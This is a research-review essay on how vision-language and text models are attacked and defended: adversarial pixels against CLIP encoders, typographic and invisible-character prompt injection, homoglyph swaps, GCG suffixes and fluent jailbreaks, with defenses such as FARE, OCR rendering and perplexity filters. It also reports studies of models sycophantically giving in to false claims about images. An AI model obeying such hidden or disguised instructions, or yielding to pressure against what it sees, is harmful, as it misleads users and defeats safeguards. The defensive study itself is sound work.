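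When the perturbation budget is large, pixel changes can form harmful text. Jailbreak researchers often set the budget at 64/255 or more, which allows changes anyone would notice, because someone who shows their own picture to a chatbot has no reason to hide them. A humanlike model should ignore even strong noise if it means nothing to people, but it would read any legible words an attacker added within that budget.

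### Replacing the image encoder

Many open vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, and these scores are easy to manipulate. Salvatore and colleagues report that photographs typically score about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", while random noise scores about 0.25. But a search starting from noise could find images that scored 0.6.

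In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the encoder more robust with a form of adversarial training they named FARE. If φ is the new encoder and φ₀ the original one, training solves:

minimize over φ the sum over images of [ maximum over allowed δ of |φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)|² ]

The new encoder learns to give an attacked picture the features that the original encoder gave the clean version. Training uses no labels, human judgments or brain data. Because the features of clean pictures stay roughly the same, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues trained it for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

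The first tests used attacks that a user would hardly notice. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps, searching for pixel changes that would make LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, reply with an exact sentence, such as false financial advice. When each pixel value could change by up to 4/255 of its full range, all 150 attempts worked with the original encoder and none worked with the FARE encoder trained against changes of that size. Attacks with only 500 steps were much less successful, so a short test would have made the defense look unnecessary.

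To test jailbreaks, they optimized an image against each version of the model and paired it with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many got a harmful answer.

| Perturbation budget | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

At 16/255, the attack added 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and only 2 with FARE. At 64/255, it added 24 and 10, respectively. But the model complied with about a third of the requests even when the image was unaltered, and a better encoder can't fix that. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since jailbreak attacks are still improving.

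*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) used encoders adversarially trained on a much larger scale. They had the lowest jailbreak rates of the encoders tested at a budget of 128/255, although attacks involving identity and threats remained a problem for every model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also report much less toxic output under jailbreak attacks of every strength they tried. Their main tests measured how well LLaVA answers questions about pictures and describes them, with captions scored by CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions that people wrote. The attack in these tests has a budget of 8/255 and runs again, with more precise calculations, on the pictures where its first stage failed.

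| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| Adversarially trained on web images and captions | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language part | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

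FARE's caption score had been 38.98 under a simpler attack at the same budget, so most of its apparent robustness disappeared under the stronger attack. Malik and colleagues blame the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original features. The encoder trained on web images has no such requirement, but LLaVA had to repeat its usual training to work with it. With that encoder, LLaVA lost about 4 points on clean captions, compared with almost 13 with FARE.

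The encoder was also essential. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the language part around an ordinary CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell to about 55 and the attacked score to zero. Adding random noise to the picture helped an ordinary model, even against an attacker who averaged gradients over noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say this protection does not extend to an attacker who fully adapts to the defense.

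### Do robust encoders see more as people do?

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested whether FARE makes CLIP more humanlike. In their main test, NIGHTS, people had chosen which of two pictures was more similar to a reference picture. The version of CLIP used in LLaVA predicted 81.7% of these choices, and its FARE counterpart predicted 87.2%. On another test, with distorted image patches, the figure rose from 65.6% to 73.2%. Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on clean images somewhat, but here it improved the results.

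Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders on the human choices, without attacks in training. Their results for a smaller version of CLIP separate the effect of matching human choices from that of adversarial training. The attack changes the reference picture by up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Human choices predicted | Human choices predicted under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% |
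| Original CLIP, fine-tuned on human choices | 94.8% | 0.5% |
| FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| FARE, fine-tuned on human choices | 95.3% | 80.8% |

The fine-tuned original encoder matched people better than the plain FARE encoder did, yet it had almost no robustness to attack. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who also trained on human similarity judgments, did not test their models against this sort of attack, and the result is not encouraging for their method. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people. Training on human judgments of unaltered pictures does little to suppress those features, because an encoder can match the judgments and still react to the features.

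Fine-tuning added 9 points to the already robust encoder, so human data may be a useful supplement. Croce and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning made the encoder rely on a few features suited to this test, most of which were already robust. The gains from FARE may also be specific to similarity judgments, since Qian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were no closer to monkey brains than ordinary ones.

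A robust encoder can also protect the filters that screen images before they reach a model or a training set. Croce and colleagues built a filter that labels an image by finding the most similar one in a reference collection. With ordinary CLIP, it caught 91.6% of pornographic images, but only 4.2% after an attack at 8/255 that aimed to make them look safe. With a FARE encoder, it caught 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after. The attacker knew the encoder but not the reference collection, so the filter might catch fewer images under a better-informed attack.

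### Text that the model reads correctly

A picture can also carry a harmful request as legible text. This text looks the same to a person and to the model, unlike text with hidden characters. The attack works when the model's safety training, which mostly concerns typed requests, doesn't cover the same request in a picture.

Published evaluations support the view that this attack depends on the model's ability to read text in pictures. In *MultiTrust* (2024), several models that read poorly neither refused nor followed the requests in pictures full of text. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) reports that LLaVA could not accurately read the words in such pictures, while two other models could. According to *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), attacks succeed more often when the model's representation of the picture is close to its representation of the same words as text.

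However, a model can read the text without obeying it. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) found that smaller models often read instructions in pictures accurately but were less likely to be influenced by them. In *MultiTrust*, GPT-4-Vision and Claude 3, two of the leading models of 2024, refused jailbreaks far more often than most other models. Better perception would therefore not stop this attack, and could make it more effective against a model that currently reads badly.

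A model with a robust encoder might resist harmful text in pictures simply because it reads less of it, so its resistance could be misleading. In tests by Malik and colleagues, FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.86% to 31.0%. But their largest encoder trained on web images scored 42.26%, so robustness to pixel changes doesn't have to come with poor reading.

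An image can weaken the effect of a model's safety training even when it contains nothing to misperceive. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that LLaVA gave harmful answers to 15% of a set of harmful requests when they were sent as text alone, and to 34% when a blank image was added. The blank image made the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests less distinct.

The defense in *VLM-GUARD* acts on the language side. It compares the language model's internal activity on harmful and harmless questions to find the directions that separate them. When a new request falls on the harmful side, the defense strengthens that part of the activity, which makes a refusal more likely. This lowered the rate from 34% to 6% with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% on requests that made sense only with a picture. The results cover one small model, but they show that a defense can work without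 changing how the model processes images.

### Pressing a model to deny what it sees

A user can also show a model a photograph of a dog and insist that there is no dog in it. Researchers call it sycophancy when the model gives in. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with more brainlike encoders are less likely to give in.

They studied 12 open models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. To measure brain alignment, they used each encoder's features to predict eight people's fMRI responses to photographs, then correlated the predictions with the real responses. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Shao and colleagues also used to guide their networks. Each model then received 6,400 prompts, for a total of 76,800, covering five kinds of false claim and ten levels of persuasion. Some claims misnamed objects or denied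 that they were there. If a model disagreed, they sent a second, more forceful message, and they counted agreement at either stage as giving in.

Between 3.7% and 99.5% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. Overall brain alignment did not significantly predict a model's rate (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). The correlation was stronger for early visual cortex, a region that Shah and colleagues label V1–V3 although it also includes V4 (r = −0.441). They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the correlation for many random resamples of the 12 models. The 95% interval ran from −0.740 to −0.031, excluding zero. The table shows six of the models.

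| Model | Alignment with early visual cortex | Prompts on which the model gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.356 | 60.2% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 8.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 98.6% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.273 | 99.5% |

Shah and colleagues propose that an encoder that captures edges and positions faithfully gives the language model a firmer "visual anchor" against false claims. They call the correlation "statistically reliable", but 12 models are too few to support that. The usual test statistic for a correlation among n models is:

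t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.441 × √10 / √(1 − 0.194) ≈ −1.55

If alignment and giving in were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about 15% of the time. The standard 95% interval, about −0.81 to 0.18, includes zero. Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow with so few data points. Even Shah and colleagues' permutation test, which counts only negative correlations, gives p = 0.071. Early visual cortex was also the best of six regions, and none of these figures is adjusted for that choice.

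They also found that the correlation stayed negative whichever of the 12 models they left out, and put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.001. That figure would be right if the 12 results were independent, but any two of them share 10 of their 11 models. Leaving out PaliGemma2 weakened the correlation to −0.325.

They also compared the six brain regions with the five kinds of false claim. Of the 30 correlations, only the one between early visual cortex and denying that an object exists had p below 0.05 (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). Chance alone would produce 1.5 such results on average, and this one was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The four most resistant models had slightly higher average alignment than the other eight in all six regions, but none of the differences was significant.

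The measure of giving in is also flawed because every claim was false. A model that always answers "agree" scores 100% and one that always answers "disagree" scores 0%, whatever the picture shows. This might explain why SmolVLM-256M agreed with 88.6% of the first messages and its close relative SmolVLM-500M with almost none. Three other models all agreed with exactly 80.7% of the first messages, which is hard to explain if each was assessing the pictures independently. Two of these, both from the LFM family, also had identical rates after the second message, and the one labeled 8B actually had 450 million parameters. Adding true claims would show which models were using the pictures at all.

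The "visual anchor" explanation also fits the method poorly. Shah and colleagues averaged each encoder's features over all positions in the picture before comparing them with the brain, which discards much of the information about where things are. Early visual cortex is organized by position, so the score is a poor measure of whether an encoder captures that organization. The language model's training may matter more than its encoder. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest alignment with early visual cortex, but 73.1% of the prompts succeeded against it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model from the same family, had somewhat lower alignment, and only 8.5% of the prompts succeeded.

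Even a solid correlation here would not be evidence about jailbreaks, because the test measures whether a model abandons a correct description under pressure. A model could do that readily and still refuse harmful requests, or the reverse. The researchers also compared existing models rather than training any to be more brainlike. Shao and colleagues did train classifiers this way, and guidance from V1 and V2 gave the smallest gains against pixel attacks.

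No published study appears to have trained a vision-language model for humanlike perception and then tested it against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues suggest fine-tuning encoders to match early visual cortex and repeating their test. Adding pixel-based jailbreaks to that experiment would make it much more relevant to security. A FARE encoder would be the obvious comparison because it already reduces jailbreaks without brain data.

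## Text that looks different to a model and to a person

A chatbot that accepts only text has no image encoder to attack, but its input can still differ from what a person sees on the screen. A person recognizes the shapes of letters, while a language model receives numbers that stand for characters, grouped into tokens by a program called a tokenizer.

Under the Unicode standard, computers store the word "cat" as the numbers 99, 97 and 116. The Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that most fonts draw exactly like the Latin "a", but its number is 1072. Replacing the "a" with this letter produces a word that still looks like "cat" but is stored as 99, 1072 and 116. A model's tokenizer probably has a single common token for the first version and has to build the second from rarer pieces.

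Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, made this swap in the word "paypal". Google Translate correctly translated the original into Russian as "PayPal", but it translated the altered version as the Russian word for "father". The researchers also used invisible characters, backspaces, and control codes that display text in a different order from how it is stored. A sentence that appeared on screen as "Send money to account 1234" came out in French with the account number 4321.

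Replacing even a small share of letters with look-alikes changes many words. If each letter has a 20% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word stays intact only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that, at that rate, a detector of AI-written text caught 59% of samples, down from 100%. Large language models are less affected. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models can undo many look-alikes but miss some that people read easily.

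### Giving each character its shape

A network represents each character as a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists normally start out random, so the two versions of "a" have unrelated embeddings unless the training text connects them. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) instead draws each character as a 24 × 24 picture and uses the 576 pixel values as its embedding, so characters that look alike get similar embeddings.

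Researchers randomly replaced characters in sentences with variants such as accented letters. Six people who retyped the altered sentences recovered at least 93% of the characters, even when 80% had been replaced. The scores of programs that label each word's part of speech fell below 60% of normal when only 40% of the characters had been replaced.

Visual embeddings alone helped a lot with converting spelling to pronunciation but slightly lowered scores for part-of-speech tagging. The researchers also trained networks on text with random look-alike swaps, a mild form of adversarial training that doesn't search for the most damaging swaps. With half the characters replaced, this training raised the part-of-speech score by 12 points, and adding visual embeddings brought the gain to about 20. Human similarity judgments likewise helped CLIP most after adversarial training.

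A simpler method replaced every unusual character with the standard letter that looked most like it. This restored performance almost to normal against simple accent marks, without changing the network. Combining visual embeddings with training on swaps usually worked better against more varied replacements, but performance remained well below normal. A system that groups words into phrases scored less than 60% of its normal result when 90% of characters were replaced.

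### Rendering the text and reading it back

In their 2021 paper, Boucher and colleagues proposed a defense that works with existing models. A program draws the text as an image, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image back into text, and the model receives only the result. Invisible characters don't appear in the image, so they don't reach the model.

The researchers tested OCR as a defense for an English-to-French translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each type of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike characters. But OCR also misreads some ordinary text, which lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 6.2% on unaltered sentences. The researchers warn that the extra computation may also be impractical for some applications.

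The defense moves the problem from character codes to pixels, where an attacker can look for new weaknesses. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) added as many as five accent-like marks to a sentence. An evolutionary search chose the marks and their positions using only the model's outputs. The targets included two systems protected by OCR and one that translates directly from images of text. The second and third rows use chrF, a translation score based on matching strings of characters.

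| System | Unaltered text | Five added marks |
|---|---|---|
| OCR, then a toxic-comment classifier | 87.6% correct | 31.8% correct |
| OCR, then English-to-French translation | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German-to-English translation from images | 57.9 | 24.5 |

The marks are visible but hardly affect reading. The researchers asked 194 people whether 12 marked sentences were toxic, and at least 93.8% gave the right answer for each of the six that the classifier had got wrong. The OCR program differed from the one used in 2021, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can read text from an image and still be much easier to fool than a person.

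Deleting all such marks before drawing the text stops this attack completely. This requires only a lookup rule, not vision. The 2021 paper likewise recommends deleting invisible characters and mapping look-alikes to their common forms where OCR is impractical. But some languages need their accents, and a complete list of look-alikes is hard to compile because Unicode already had more than 143,000 characters in 2021.

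### Language models that read pixels

A more thorough approach is to build a language model with no tokenizer. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, which draws text as an image and cuts it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. During training, the model reconstructs patches hidden from it. Researchers then fine-tune it for a task such as judging whether a review is positive.

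*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared PIXEL with BERT, a token-based model trained on broadly similar text. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy on film reviews and PIXEL lost 3.5%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT lost 23.7% and PIXEL lost 7.2%. Typos made BERT split words into more pieces, which lengthened its input by almost 30%, while PIXEL's input stayed about the same length.

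PIXEL is weaker on clean text. In another experiment on film reviews, it reached 85.9% accuracy and BERT reached 92.3%. Combining these figures with the accuracy losses from typos suggests that at 40% typos PIXEL would be right about 83% of the time and BERT about 73%, so PIXEL's advantage appears only when the text is badly garbled. PIXEL was also harder to train. BERT learned the sentence-pair task in every run, but PIXEL failed in some runs even at the best settings. When PIXEL succeeded, it typically needed 21 passes through the data to reach its best result, while BERT needed 3.

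PIXEL can't write text, but *PIXAR* (2024) introduced a model that generates text as images. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) extended it to eight languages and 477 million parameters. On GLUE, a set of English language tasks, the finished MIXAR model averaged 73.8, close to GPT-2's 75.6 but behind BERT's 80.0. When 10% of letters were replaced with look-alikes, the MIXAR models kept 54% to 83% of their normal accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for two token-based models.

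MIXAR still reads much less reliably than a person. On questions about short stories, the largest model's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 11.4% when 20% of letters were replaced, and to nearly zero at 50%. Yet Hu and colleagues show that the page looks almost the same even when every replaceable letter has changed. They had trained the model mainly on text in one font, and its accuracy also fell sharply on an unfamiliar font. The model appears to have learned the exact pixels of its training font more than the general shapes of letters. Training on many fonts would be an obvious remedy.

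Other designs try to keep more of the language ability of token-based models. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as its own image, because patches that cut across words make it hard to predict the next word. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) give images of text to existing vision-language models, which have already learned to read. They report that this method matches or outperforms ordinary tokens on three language tasks and tolerates typographic noise better. It also uses 70.5% less computation, they report, because one image patch can cover several tokens' worth of text. Processing text as images therefore need not be slower, although drawing the text adds some work.

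### Which jailbreaks depend on perception

These results cover translation, classification and simple questions. For jailbreaks, what matters is whether the person and the model receive different text.

| Attack | What a person sees | Defense that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | No sign of them | Rendering, or deleting the characters |
| Look-alike letters | An ordinary request | Rendering, or mapping the letters back |
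| Nonsense found by optimization | Gibberish | A filter for improbable text |
| Fluent persuasion | An ordinary request or story | None based on perception |

The clearest case is invisible text, such as instructions in an email or web page that a person can't see but a model can follow. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models on such instructions, grading 8,308 outputs, and found that models from different companies tended to pick up different hidden encodings. Rendering the email or page as an image would remove the hidden text.

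The benefit of rendering is less certain when an attacker uses these characters to disguise a harmful request. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small open models 300 harmful requests in several forms. The models complied with 22.87% of the plain requests, 17.20% of those with invisible characters and 16.87% of those with look-alikes. One model, Mistral 7B, accounts for most of the compliance. In the other four, invisible characters lowered compliance from about 5.8% to 0.9%. Cleaning up the text would therefore have made these attacks slightly more successful, since it restores the plain request, which the model still has to refuse.

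However, Maddula applied fixed rules and did not search for the characters that worked best against each model. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes jailbreaks built from invisible characters, so the fixed-rule results probably understate the threat. Disguises might also work better against a separate safety filter than against the model behind it, because a filter that processes tokens the way the detector of AI-written text does could miss requests that a larger model interprets correctly.

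Maddula also counted how often the models misunderstood a request. When the requests were in Base64, a code that people can't read by eye, the models complied with only 0.13% of them but misunderstood 65.60%. More capable models might decode such requests correctly, so the low compliance is weak evidence that they would refuse.

A vision-language model that received every prompt as an image would be safe from invisible characters, but it might refuse fewer harmful requests, as models sometimes do when the text is in a picture. Using OCR to turn the image back into text before it reaches the model avoids that problem.

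### Nonsense strings and fluent requests

Rendering doesn't help against the suffixes that GCG finds, because they consist of visible characters that OCR would simply copy. But a language model assigns such gibberish a low probability. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × sum over n tokens of log p(token, given the earlier tokens)]

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 20. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) measured perplexities of about 5.6 to 320 for plainly worded harmful requests and mostly above 6,000 for prompts built with GCG. A threshold between those ranges separates the two kinds of prompt well.

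A long ordinary passage can hide a short burst of nonsense, though. Suppose a prompt has 180 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt's perplexity is only about 37. *LatentBreak* (2025) therefore scores short stretches separately and uses the highest score. With the threshold set to block 0.5% of harmless prompts, this method cut the success of several optimized attacks to nearly zero, but meaningful jailbreak prompts still got through.

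A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would block 5,000 harmless requests out of every million. The researchers set the threshold on 600 harmless prompts from standard collections, and the rate could be higher for people who paste in error logs, code or unusual spellings. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that needs less compute. It counts characters per token, since obfuscated text tends to split into short tokens. This filter could also block unusual but harmless text.

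A fluent request, such as one that presents harmful instructions as part of a story, contains nothing for either kind of filter to detect. The person and the model read the same words, and the model fails by agreeing to help. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks, mostly of this kind, and tested six defenses against them on open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 tests.

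SmoothLLM, one of the other defenses, makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Changing 10% of the characters is enough to bring GCG's success rate below 1%, because its suffixes stop working when a few characters change. But Pratap and colleagues found that such changes raised the success rate of the fluent jailbreaks. A fluent request keeps its meaning despite a few typos, so a model that reads past typos as easily as people do will still understand what the attacker wants.
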